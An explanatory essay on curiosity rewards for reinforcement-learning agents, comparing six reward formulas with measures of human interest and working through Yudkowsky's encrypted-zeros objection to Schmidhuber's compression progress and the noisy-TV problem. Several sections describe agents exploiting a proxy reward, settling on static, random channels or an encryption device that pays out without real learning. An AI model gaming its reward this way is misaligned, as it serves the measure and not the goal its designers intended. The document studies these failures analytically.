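# Whether curiosity rewards in artificial agents track what humans find interesting

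## Formulas for curiosity and measures of human interest

Curiosity rewards are signals that designers build into an artificial agent to make it explore. They depend on the agent's own experience, and go up when the agent meets something it has rarely met, fails to predict what comes next, or learns. Ordinary rewards depend instead on success at a task, such as scoring points in a game. Researchers call curiosity rewards intrinsic rewards, and have proposed formulas for them since about 1990, using names from human psychology such as novelty, surprise, curiosity and interestingness.

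If a curiosity formula captures interest, as its name suggests, the things that score high on it should mostly be things people find interesting. Checking this requires stating each formula exactly and measuring what interests people, which is the harder of the two.

### Why designers reward exploration

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, observes the new state of its environment and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total reward it can expect. This works well when rewards are frequent, as with the running score in an arcade game, but badly when they are very rare, because until the agent receives a reward, the algorithm has no evidence of which actions lead to one. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained agents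 in a maze of nine rooms joined by corridors, from the shooting game Doom. The agents received a reward of +1 for finding a vest and zero for everything else. The shortest route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, so an agent moving at random is unlikely to reach the vest.

The usual remedy is to add an intrinsic reward to the outside one, so that the agent can still learn on the many steps when the outside reward is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, did this for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps where most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames of play, their agent with the added reward learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

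Designers mostly judge curiosity rewards by how well the resulting agents explore. Most of the engineering papers don't address the separate question of whether what the agents seek out would also interest people.

### Six families of formula

The simplest approach is to count. A novelty reward pays more for a state the less often the agent has visited it, and a common version is

$$r = \beta\,N(x)^{-1/2}$$

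where $N(x)$ is the number of visits to state $x$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The fourth visit pays half as much as the first, and the hundredth a tenth. The purpose is to send the agent where it has been least. Counting breaks down when states almost never repeat, which is the normal situation with images. Bellemare and colleagues therefore train a model that assigns a probability to each screen. If seeing a screen once more raises its probability from $\rho$ to $\rho'$, they solve for the count that would produce such a rise, $\hat N = \rho(1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho)$, so that a screen whose probability hardly moves passes for familiar. There is a price. As Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out, once there are more possible states than an agent can ever meet, what counts as rare depends entirely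 on how the model lumps states together.

A prediction-error reward, or surprise, equals how badly the agent's model predicted what it then observed. In its probabilistic form,

$$r = -\log \hat P(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $\hat P$ is the agent's estimate of the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The purpose is to send the agent where its model is wrong. Pathak and colleagues use a squared distance between the predicted and the actual next state, and they measure it on learned features, not on raw pixels. They explain why with an agent that watches leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict where each leaf will be, so an error measured on pixels would keep it watching for good. Their features keep only what helps to work out which action the agent took, and the leaves drop out. That is sensible engineering, though people do watch leaves, and some would call it time well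 spent.

Information gain pays for observations in proportion to how much they change the agent's beliefs about how its world works. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, write it as

$$r = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta \mid \text{history}, a, s')\;\|\;p(\theta \mid \text{history})\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown workings of the environment, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The formula compares beliefs after the observation (the posterior) with beliefs before it (the prior). Nobody can compute this exactly for a large neural network, so Houthooft and colleagues approximate it.

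Learning progress looks at performance instead of beliefs. If $e_n$ is the agent's error on some activity and $e_{n+1}$ its error on the same activity after one more piece of experience, then

$$r = e_n - e_{n+1}$$

Rewarding learning progress is meant to keep the agent on activities at which it is getting better. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues used learning progress to steer a real robot, which led it to concentrate on situations that were neither too predictable nor too unpredictable. Measuring progress in a large environment with little computation has been difficult. Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to do it, but *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) derives an approximation that needs little computation and reports that it produced efficient exploration on several hard benchmarks.

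Compression progress is the number of bits by which the agent's description of its past observations shrinks as it learns. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, who offers it as a theory of human interest too, defines it as

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

where $h$ is the whole history of observations and $C(p,h)$ the length of its description under compressor $p$. Both compressors work on the same history, so the reward reflects only the improvement. The purpose is to lead the agent to regularities it has not yet discovered but can.

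Empowerment is the odd one out. It measures how much influence the agent's actions have over what it observes next:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the agent could pass from its actions $A_t$ to its later observations $S_{t+1}$. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. When outcomes don't depend on chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. In a ten-by-ten maze with plans of five moves, the cell with the lowest empowerment has 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) and the cell with the highest has 5.52 bits (46 cells). The measure is meant to find states that keep options open, and Salge and colleagues state that they did not design it for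 exploring. Empowerment also depends a good deal on what the agent observes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this explicit with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

Apart from empowerment, the families are more closely related than their names suggest. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models, information gain never exceeds $1/\hat N$, where $\hat N$ is the number of times the agent has in effect seen a state. A state with a count of a thousand can therefore teach the agent very little, though a state it has never seen may also teach it nothing. Houthooft and colleagues show that compression progress, under ideal fitting, becomes information gain with the two distributions it compares swapped, and the swap made no significant difference in their experiments. Herrmann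 and Schmidhuber nonetheless distinguish information gain, learning progress and compression progress. Learning progress can use any measure of error, while compression progress also counts the length of the model itself. They also object that all three reward the agent only after it has done the learning, which is too late to help it decide what to study.

### Three sources of symbols

A small example shows what some of these formulas reward. Suppose an agent watches three machines that each print a 0 or a 1 at every step. The first always prints 0, the second prints the result of a fair coin toss, and the third repeats a string of eight symbols, say 01101000, which the agent does not know in advance.

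For each machine, the agent keeps a pair of tallies for each of the eight places in a cycle. To estimate the probability of a symbol at a given place, it adds ½ to the number of times it has seen that symbol there, then divides by its number of visits to that place plus 1. This is a two-outcome version of the rule that Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) give their simulated agents in *Merits of Curiosity*. Prediction error is the negative logarithm of the estimated probability, in bits. Information gain is the divergence between the estimates before and after a symbol. Learning progress is the expected fall in average prediction error from one pass through the cycle to the next.

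Every estimate starts at ½, so the first prediction error is 1 bit, whichever machine printed the symbol. One observation raises the estimate for the observed symbol to ¾, an information gain of 0.21 bits. The errors start to differ between machines on the second pass. Where the same symbol returns, the error falls by 0.58 bits to 0.42. The coin repeats its earlier symbol only half the time, and the error is 2 bits when it does not. Its average error rises to 1.21 bits, so learning progress on the coin is briefly negative. After 1,000 symbols, the agent has visited each place 125 times.

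| Source | Prediction error, start | Prediction error, after 1,000 | Information gain, start | Information gain, after 1,000 | Learning progress, start | Learning progress, after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Fair coin | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Repeating pattern | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

(All figures are bits per symbol; those for the coin after its first symbol are averages.)

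Prediction error keeps rewarding the agent for watching the coin for as long as it watches, a weakness researchers call the noisy TV problem. Information gain and learning progress both eventually fall to zero, as they should, because the agent has nothing left to learn from any of the machines. Empowerment would be zero throughout, since an agent that only watches has no influence on what the machines print.

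The rows for the constant machine and the repeating pattern are identical because this agent learns all 256 eight-bit strings, including 00000000, at the same rate. An agent that tried short patterns before long ones would learn the zeros sooner and get less reward from them, but the difference would reflect only how much there was to learn.

The rewards in the table don't measure whether the pattern is worth knowing. The sequence 01101000 is the standard computer code for the letter h, so it could be part of a message, but it could equally be a record of eight coin tosses, repeated in a loop. The rewards would be the same in both cases, while a person who learned the pattern's source might care about it in one case and not the other.

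### Four ways to measure human interest

In *People's naïve belief about curiosity and interest*, Aslan, Fastrich and colleagues (2021) review questionnaires, trivia tasks, eye-tracking and brain imaging, and find no agreed measure of curiosity or interest in any of them. Comparisons of human interest with curiosity formulas therefore rely on four proxy measures.

The most direct way to measure human interest is to ask people to rate how interesting they find each item in a set. This gives a number for each item, which can be correlated with a formula's scores. However, raters disagree with one another, which limits how well any formula could predict their ratings. The best attainable score is called the noise ceiling. Ratings also take little effort to give, since raters don't have to spend further time on the items they call interesting.

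In a free-choice experiment, people are offered several activities, with no payment for preferring one over another, and the experimenter records how long they spend on each. Time spent on one activity is time not spent on the others, so the choice can be evidence of interest, but people may also choose an activity because it is easy or because they have tired of the previous one.

Another approach places people and agents in the same environment and compares their behavior, such as which parts of a game they visit and in what order. This requires no self-report, but similar paths can have different causes. A human player already knows what doors and ladders are for, and so may go straight to a place that a curious agent visits because the place is new to it.

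The last measure uses what a community has singled out, such as the results that mathematicians chose to name and teach. Researchers then test whether a formula ranks the selected items above the rest. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that a selected item outranks an unselected one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Such selections can draw on years of expert attention, but they also reflect usefulness and luck as well as interest.

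These measures can give different results for the same object. Gruaz and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults accepted the risk of an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. Measured by free choice, the secret was very interesting, but probably no community would single it out, and someone who had just heard it might well rate it disappointing.

What people find interesting also changes over time and with their goals. Gkitsakis, Kaloudis and colleagues (2023), in *Cube Query Interestingness*, studied people exploring a database and scored each query on several dimensions. No single dimension dominated, although surprise and relevance to the user's goals seemed to matter most. Surprise lost weight as time went on and novelty gained some later, so ratings from early and late in a session would reflect different mixtures of these dimensions. Relevance is a problem for using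 a curiosity formula to measure human interest, because none of the six formulas has a term for the person's goals.

Even when the measure of human interest stays the same, the setting can affect which formula fits. Gruaz and colleagues report that different experiments have successfully described human exploration with novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress and empowerment, which are nearly all the formulas considered here. They suspect the results vary because the best way to explore depends on the environment. Their simulations lend this some support, since rewards for reducing uncertainty did well in a highly branched maze, while rewards for finding rare states did better in environments with many dead ends. If people adapt in the same way, a formula's match with human behaviour in one task is weak evidence that it will match in another.

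### Wanting to know and finding worthwhile

Part of the confusion comes from treating curiosity and interest as the same thing. Curiosity is wanting to find something out, while interest is judging something worth attention. A person can be curious without being interested, as with the magic trick, and a lifelong gardener can be interested in gardening on a day when they have no particular question in mind.

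Psychologists distinguish curiosity from interest in roughly this way. Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, describe curiosity as a response to a specific gap in one's knowledge. It may be unpleasant while it lasts, and it fades once the gap closes. Interest begins with some feature of the thing, feels mostly good, and continues after the first answer. Ordinary speakers seem to agree. Aslan and colleagues asked 126 American adults to define both words. Respondents described curiosity as fleeting and linked it to uncertainty, while they described interest as stable and linked it to hobbies and deep knowledge. None thought the two were exactly the same. Aslan and colleagues caution that these are everyday labels for vague feelings, and that neither has a single correct definition.

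The formulas come closer to describing curiosity, but still only loosely. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes someone reading a novel in which there is a splash of dark fluid on a wall. The reader wants to know how it got there, and stops pursuing the question once the book answers it. A standard curious agent has no such question and is rewarded for anything novel or surprising it encounters.

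Several of the formulas do resemble curiosity in that their rewards run out. Information gain on the repeating pattern falls to zero once the agent knows the pattern, whereas human interest often deepens with knowledge. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that people call a thing interesting because they sense that it holds more to learn, so the right quantity is expected future progress rather than past progress. That would explain why some experts never tire of their subject. It would not distinguish the letter h from the looped coin tosses, which offer exactly the same amount to learn.

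### When the formula becomes the goal

If a formula correlates well with one of the four measures of human interest, that is enough to predict which of a fixed set of items people will like. Using the formula as an agent's reward requires much more, because the agent will look for whatever scores highest, including things that were never in the data.

The general difficulty is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The law applies to any computable quantity used as a proxy for what one cares about. Suppose people rate a hundred short films and give the less predictable ones higher ratings. None of the films consists of static, because nobody would include static in such a set, but an agent that is rewarded for unpredictability and free to choose what it watches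 will choose static. Unpredictability tracked interest among the kinds of films the experimenters sampled, and the agent chose something outside that range.

Gruaz and colleagues work out where an agent would end up if it maximised each reward for long enough to know its environment well. An agent rewarded for surprise settles where outcomes are random. One rewarded for novelty visits all states almost equally often, and one rewarded for empowerment stays where it has the most options and avoids remote states. An agent rewarded for information gain eventually gets no reward anywhere and acts at random. None of these behaviours looks much like a person following an interest, although each reward has described human exploration well in an experiment with the right environment.

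Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and the damage depends on how hard the agent optimises and whether its world contains anything to exploit. An agent can maximise surprise harmlessly for a long time in a world without sources of randomness such as coin flips or television static. But a correlation in recorded data can't show whether a formula would still track human interest once an agent pursued it as a goal. Testing that requires letting an agent pursue the formula and then asking people whether what it found is interesting.

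## Compression progress and the encrypted-zeros counterexample

Compression progress comes with the largest claim about people of the six formulas. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposes it both as a reward for machines and as an explanation of why humans enjoy science, music and jokes. The best-known objection is a thought experiment about an agent that takes the formula as its goal.

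### Beauty and its rate of change

Schmidhuber's theory starts with beauty. The number of bits an observer needs to store something, such as a face or a melody, depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who has seen thousands of faces can store a new one as a standard face plus a list of deviations. Among comparable things, Schmidhuber calls the one that needs the fewest bits the most beautiful to that observer. He thinks this is why people like faces close to the average, and why many like faces that resemble their own, which they see every day in the mirror.

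Interest is the rate at which beauty changes. On a web page that summarises the theory, Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, writes it as

$$I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) - B(D, O(t-1))$$

where $D$ is the data, $O(t)$ is the state of the observer at time $t$, and $B$ is minus the number of bits that the observer needs for $D$. If a tune costs a listener 900 bits on Monday and 700 on Tuesday, its interest over that day is 200. Once the cost stops falling the tune is boring, though it may still be beautiful. A dark room is boring because it leaves nothing to compress, and a screen of white noise is boring because nobody will ever compress it.

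Schmidhuber applies the same rule to science and music. Newton's law of gravity is a short program that compresses the record of every falling apple, and he reserves the word "discovery" for savings of that size. A listener gets bored with a song after hearing it ten times in a row but can't make sense of one whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar, so the best song to play next is somewhere in between. He suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music has a smaller audience than pop because its regularities are harder to hear, and that people who have studied them tend to like it more.

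One of Schmidhuber's examples is a joke that the "Four Big F's" driving living things are feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader who expects a fourth F needs extra bits to encode the last word, but fewer once they see how it fits. Schmidhuber equates the fun with the bits saved. A random word in the same place would be just as surprising but not funny, because the reader would never find a way to encode it in fewer bits.

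This explains why the joke needs a connection as well as a surprise, but it explains less well how funny the joke is. Schmidhuber estimates that getting the joke saves only a few bits. Noticing that a list of a thousand names is in alphabetical order isn't funny, even though it saves about 8,500 bits.

He also excludes from the theory pleasure that comes from sources other than learning, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that someone loves because it recalls a first kiss. The theory therefore doesn't cover much of what people call beautiful. In 2008 he described his supporting examples as anecdotal and proposed experiments in which people would rate their enjoyment while they learned to predict a sequence.

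### The exchange in 2009

On 3 October 2009, Schmidhuber presented the theory at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, reports that he spoke of a robot in a dark room and of caricaturists who capture a famous face in a few lines. The magazine's reporter was unconvinced and asked where the compression was in a Jackson Pollock painting. The reporter argued that even if simple equations lie behind the splashes, people admire the painting rather than the equations.

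Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the question session. His fullest account is in a 2016 Stanford lecture, with a transcript in *AI Alignment* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. As he tells it, Schmidhuber had proposed gains in compression as the one goal an AI would need, because science and art both increase compression. Yudkowsky agreed about science, but said that far larger gains would come from a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros with a secret key and then reveals the key.

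Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* adds that the device generates its keys internally and at random. If the agent chose the key instead, it would already have the key in its history and could compress the stream from the start.

The two men's accounts don't quite agree on what Schmidhuber was proposing. Yudkowsky recalls him calling compression gain the "best and most moral" goal for an AI. The New Atlantis mentions no moral claim, and Schmidhuber is more guarded in the 2008 paper, where he treats curiosity as an addition to outside rewards and explicitly sets aside the possibility that it could do harm. The moral claim therefore rests on Yudkowsky's recollection. His objection doesn't depend on it, since Schmidhuber does recommend compression progress as a reward for artificial agents in the 2008 paper and likens the resulting behaviour to that of scientists and artists.

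Yudkowsky calls this mistake an unforeseen maximum. A designer thinks of several things an agent might do, sees that the highest-scoring one is also good, and concludes that the agent will do it. But the agent chooses from a larger set of options. Yudkowsky suspects that people overlook options like the encryption device because they look for options by imagining things they would want. An agent that settles on static when its designers had only interesting films in mind fails in the same way, though rewarding compression progress was supposed to keep agents from settling on static.

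### A million zeros

Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 128-bit key, using a cipher that treats each block of data differently. The result looks like a million coin tosses. (If the cipher encrypted every block the same way, identical blocks of zeros would become identical blocks of output, which any compressor could shorten.) Suppose also that a program for the cipher takes 4,000 bits, a reasonable size for a compact one.

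Schmidhuber's reward compares the old and new descriptions of the same history, which here is the stream followed by the key.

| What the agent stores | Old description | New description, first key | New description, later keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stream, symbol by symbol | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The key | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| The cipher program | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| The number of zeros | 0 | 20 | 20 |
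| Total | 1,000,128 | 4,148 | 148 |
| Reward | | 995,980 | 999,980 |

(All figures are in bits. From the second key on, the agent already has the cipher program and need not pay for it again.)

The agent gets slightly more reward from the second key than from the first, and the same amount from every later key as from the second. Yudkowsky claimed only that this would beat science and art, but no other activity could yield noticeably more reward for an agent that can take in only so much data per second. An agent can save each bit only once, so its total lifetime reward can't exceed the number of bits it has taken in. (Forgetting something and learning it again doesn't help, because the agent loses as much reward by forgetting as it gains by relearning.) The device returns more than 99.98 percent of that limit.

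Science does worse by this measure because much of its data yields no reward. Much of what a telescope records is already predictable, and much of the rest is noise that no theory will remove.

Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, a million bits take ten seconds to arrive, so the device could supply a nearly perfect breakthrough every ten seconds for as long as it ran.

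### Which agents the device would catch

An agent with unlimited computing power would gain nothing, because it could try every key, find the right one before the device revealed it, and store the stream in about 4,000 bits from the beginning.

Appealing to an ideal compressor saves the theory but leaves it with nothing to explain. *Coherence Progress*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote with Schaul, Pape and colleagues, points out that an ideal compressor can make no learning progress because it has nothing to improve. It would get no reward from either Newton's law or the key. Schmidhuber's definition of interest was always about observers with limited computing power, which the device can exploit. An agent that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about five trillion years on average to find a 128-bit key by trial. This assumes that the agent knows no shortcut through the cipher.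 If it found one, the device would need a better cipher.

Moshe Looks, then at Google, works out the intermediate cases in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). Looks credits the objection to Steve Rayhawk, whose version uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. The two versions are nearly the same, because in one common way of using a cipher, encrypting zeros produces exactly such a sequence, with the key as the seed.

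Looks shows that the agent's gain depends on how it counts computing time. If it ignores time, it can store the first few symbols of the sequence together with an instruction to try every seed until one fits. That description is already short, so learning the seed saves nothing. Schmidhuber also proposes a measure in which each doubling of the running time adds one bit. Looks finds that the gain under this measure is at most logarithmic in the length of the seed, which for a 128-bit key is about 7 bits instead of a million. The long search adds about 128 bits to the total for the old description, but the new description has to include the 128-bit key, so the two almost cancel.

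An agent can describe the stream this briefly only by accepting a description it could never decompress. "Try every key" is a correct recipe for the stream, but following it would take trillions of years. Schmidhuber (2010) writes in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that in practical applications a compressor has to keep up with incoming data on a fixed number of computations per second. Such a compressor can't use the recipe, so it needs a million bits to store the stream until the key arrives. Looks also concludes that the principle was meant for agents with too little computing power to search for seeds.

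### Whether the agent would get bored

A person would probably lose interest in the device after a few keys. Looks takes it as obvious that most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting, and that seems right, though nobody appears to have run the experiment.

Schmidhuber's agents get bored as they return to material they have learned to compress, because their reward falls, and he wants the part of the agent that chooses actions to anticipate this. But a stream encrypted with a fresh key is new material, so the agent wouldn't tire of it just from knowing that it will turn out to be zeros. Without the key, it can't work out the encrypted symbols from that knowledge and still has to store all million of them.

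One of Schmidhuber's own examples, from his 2010 paper, has the same structure. An agent lives in a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next red box. This routine soon becomes predictable, but it still earns reward because the patterns are always new. Schmidhuber presents this as the theory working properly. The encryption device differs from a red box only in that its contents are very dull.

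Whether the agent gets bored depends on what "compressor" means in the reward formula. If it means a general method, like the program that makes zip files, then after a few rounds the method would include a rule such as "if a short string follows a stream, try it as a key". The formula runs the old compressor on a history that already contains the new key, so the old compressor would shrink the stream as well as the new one does. The reward would then be zero, and the agent would get bored. If "compressor" instead means the particular program that reproduces the agent's history, the old program contains the stream in full and the new one doesn't, so the reward is still almost a million bits.

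The 2008 paper supports both readings. Its formal measure, the length of a program that computes the history, fits the second, while its example of a neural network whose predictions gradually improve is closer to the first. The web page's definition of interest favours the second, because it compares only how many bits the observer needs to encode the stream before and after learning.

The first reading is the better defence, but it applies to too many cases. A seasoned reader of detective novels already knows how to go back over the clues once the murderer is named. By the same reasoning, the solution of the fortieth novel should give that reader very little reward, yet people do read that many. The defence could also fail if the device changed its cipher from time to time and revealed the new program along with the key.

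Schaul and colleagues distinguish two sources of compression progress that these readings conflate. One is improvement in the compressor, and the other is new data that fits with old data. They call progress from the second source coherence progress and measure it with a fixed compressor. If that compressor includes the decryption rule, it will find a strong connection between every stream and its key, so the device would never stop rewarding an agent that maximised coherence progress.

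Schaul and colleagues tried coherence progress on Wikipedia articles about animals. Starting from "Human", it chose "Chimpanzee", then "Hippopotamus", "Jaguar" and "Leopard", and it never chose an empty or scrambled article. They describe the results as arguably on a par with the values a human would give, but they didn't collect any human judgments.

### Two amendments by Looks

Looks accepts that compression progress is part of human interest, and suggests two changes. The first is to weight progress by the importance of the data, so that progress on faces, books or relationships between people counts for a lot and progress on a pseudorandom sequence counts for nothing. He thinks even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of bodily experience. He concedes the weighted principle is less elegant.

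The weights would certainly resolve the encryption-device counterexample. But they would also determine much of what the theory was supposed to explain, since someone has to decide what matters before applying the formula, and *Looks* gives no rule for deciding.

His second change concerns impatience. Economists usually assume that people discount future rewards exponentially, so that a reward $r$ due in $t$ steps is worth $r\gamma^t$ now, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Under this rule, a person's preference between two rewards never changes as they get closer. Experiments suggest that humans and many animals follow something closer to a hyperbola, $r/(1+t)$, which leads them to change their minds. Suppose a person can take a reward of 6 or wait two more steps for a reward of 10. Ten steps before the smaller reward is due, the two are worth 0.55 and 0.77, so the person plans to wait for the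 larger one. When the smaller reward is available, they are worth 6 and 3.3, and the person takes the smaller one.

Looks infers from this that people can't be trusted to pace their own enjoyment, and that they prefer works that pace it for them. A cinema audience, for example, can't skip to the ending as a reader can. He offers no test of this idea. It may well be right about films, but it doesn't help with the counterexample, because a device that released one key every ten minutes would pace its rewards well.

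Schmidhuber knew of the objection by 2010, as Looks thanks him and Rayhawk for discussions. He seems never to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is a revision of the theory that he and Vincent Herrmann made sixteen years later, for other reasons.

### Interest as progress still to come

In a May 2026 paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber build a formal theory on their idea that interest is expected future progress. They have in mind AI systems that train on material they generate themselves. The question is whether past progress helps predict future progress.

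Herrmann and Schmidhuber answer it with a curve called a complexity profile, which shows the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of data within $r$ steps. When $r$ is small, the shortest such program contains a copy of the string. As $r$ grows, shorter but slower programs have time to finish, and the curve falls in sudden drops, or breakthroughs, separated by flat stretches. To judge a new object in context, they join it to the agent's compressed history and look at the profile of the two together. They count an object as most interesting when it and the history help compress each other.

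Their main result is about the flat stretches. Suppose an agent has followed the curve as far as a point $t$, and the last drop came at $m$. If shorter strings are more common in the world than longer ones, the chance of any further drop is roughly

$$P(\text{another drop}) \approx 2^{-(t-m)}$$

up to a correction that depends on the length of the string. Each extra unit of waiting halves the chance. The number and size of the earlier drops hardly matter, although many existing methods choose tasks by the size of recent progress.

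The chance of further compression depends on how the agent assumes the world produces strings. If the world produces them by running random programs, the chance starts higher but falls at the same rate. When the current description is 100 bits longer than $t$, a further drop is about 99 times as likely as under the first assumption, and the expected saving is about 2,500 times as large. If fast programs are also more likely than slow ones, the agent should expect almost no further progress, because it would already have found a way to compress the string if there were one.

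The theorem measures $t$ and $m$, and therefore the waiting time, in bits of complexity. Converting them to running time requires the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a halting program of a given length can run. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that most of the running times it covers are physically impossible, so they also ran experiments.

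They chose three very simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation, and ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps:

- tag systems, which repeatedly rewrite a string of letters (about 120 million programs)
- Rule 110, a row of cells that change according to their neighbours (about 34 million)
- Brainfuck, a programming language with eight one-character commands, of which they used seven (about 2.3 billion)

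When several programs with different running times printed the same output, Herrmann and Schmidhuber could plot that output's profile and measure how much progress remained after a given wait. In all three systems, the remaining progress approached zero as the wait grew. Results under the assumption that favours fast programs were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

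This is good evidence that recent progress predicts further progress on the outputs of short programs, but no person judged whether those outputs were interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also doubt that the rule holds everywhere. They expect living things and the weather to keep yielding discoveries at one scale after another, so a long record of progress would be a better predictor there than how recently the last breakthrough came.

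The revision handles half of the encryption example well. The profile of the stream alone is flat as far as any real agent could follow it, so under the new rule the agent should give up on the stream, as a person would. However, the old theory also gave no reward for an unbroken cipher.

When the device reveals the key, an agent whose history contains the stream can shorten its description from a million bits to a few thousand almost at once. This seems an especially clear case of an object and a history shortening each other. The new rule then favours the device, because it has produced the most recent progress. The device reveals a new key every ten seconds, so the wait is never long enough to deter the agent.

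Strictly, the theorem is about a fixed string and growing effort, while the device keeps adding data. But Schmidhuber and Herrmann's *Position*, in slides for a 2026 conference talk, defines interest as "expected future compression progress under further engagement", and further engagement with the device brings another million bits. The device would score even higher under a rule that gave more credit to a long, steady record of progress.

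Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider the complaint that their measure ignores content. They answer that an experienced agent would learn which kinds of material are worth the effort and adjust its expectations. That should make its forecasts more accurate, but an accurate forecast for the device is very high. The revision therefore helps an agent decide when to give up but does not answer Yudkowsky's objection. It also requires less of the theory as an account of people. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue against using language models as judges of interest because what a human could learn most from may differ from what a machine could.

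## A source of endless random novelty, tested on agents and on people

Yudkowsky's encryption device is only a thought experiment, but researchers have often built a cruder trap for curious agents, a television that shows random pictures. Agents rewarded for prediction error tend to keep watching it. Researchers have since tried something similar on people, who also kept going back to it.

### Why the reward never runs out

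Suppose an agent rewarded for surprise explores a maze containing a television with 50 channels and a button that switches to one of them at random. At first the agent predicts nothing well, so every part of the maze gives it some reward. As it learns what is behind each corner, the reward for looking there falls towards zero. But all it can learn about the television is that each channel has a one-in-50 chance of appearing, so every press still produces $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6, bits of surprise, however long the agent goes on. Eventually the television gives more reward than anything else in the maze.

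Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that even an agent with a perfect model would receive a reward equal, on average, to the entropy of what happens next, and so would look for the most random events it could find. They add that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a hidden part of the scene can have the same effect when the source isn't truly random. Before the key arrives, the stream from Yudkowsky's device is a noisy television in this sense.

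Rewards for information gain and learning progress do fade on the television, as they did on the coin in the three-machine example. A reward based on counting visits fades only if the screens repeat. After 5,000 presses, the agent has seen each of the 50 channels about 100 times, and the bonus for a channel is a tenth of what it was the first time. But if the television shows static, practically no screen repeats, so an agent that counts exact screens gets the full bonus for every one.

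### A television in a maze

Burda's team, from OpenAI, Berkeley and Edinburgh, trained agents on prediction error in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. They saw no problems from randomness in the games, so they built a maze where randomness would cause problems. Like the Doom maze that Pathak and colleagues used, it has nine rooms and a single reward of +1 for reaching a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

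The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with long enough training. The outside reward probably helped, since an agent with curiosity alone would have had little reason to leave the television.

One of the two kinds of agent used the features that Pathak and colleagues had designed to ignore leaves in a breeze. Those features still keep this television's picture, because they keep anything that reveals the agent's last action, and the picture changes when the agent presses the button.

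Results were much more favourable in the games. With no access to the score, agents using these features collected more points than a random player in 75 percent of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, each hit makes the pattern of bricks more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the opening screen, which the agent knows well, so a curious agent learns to stay alive. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels.

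Burda and colleagues suggest that the score often goes up with novelty in large part because designers lay out games so that a player who makes progress keeps meeting new things. There were exceptions, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, and a curious agent sometimes did worse than a random one.

This is some evidence that prediction error agrees with human taste, because people made these games for other people to enjoy. But the games were selected, like the hundred short films in the Goodhart's law example, since a game that gave points for watching static would not have sold.

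### Repairs to the reward

Most remedies try to separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, and a repaired reward should respond only to that kind.

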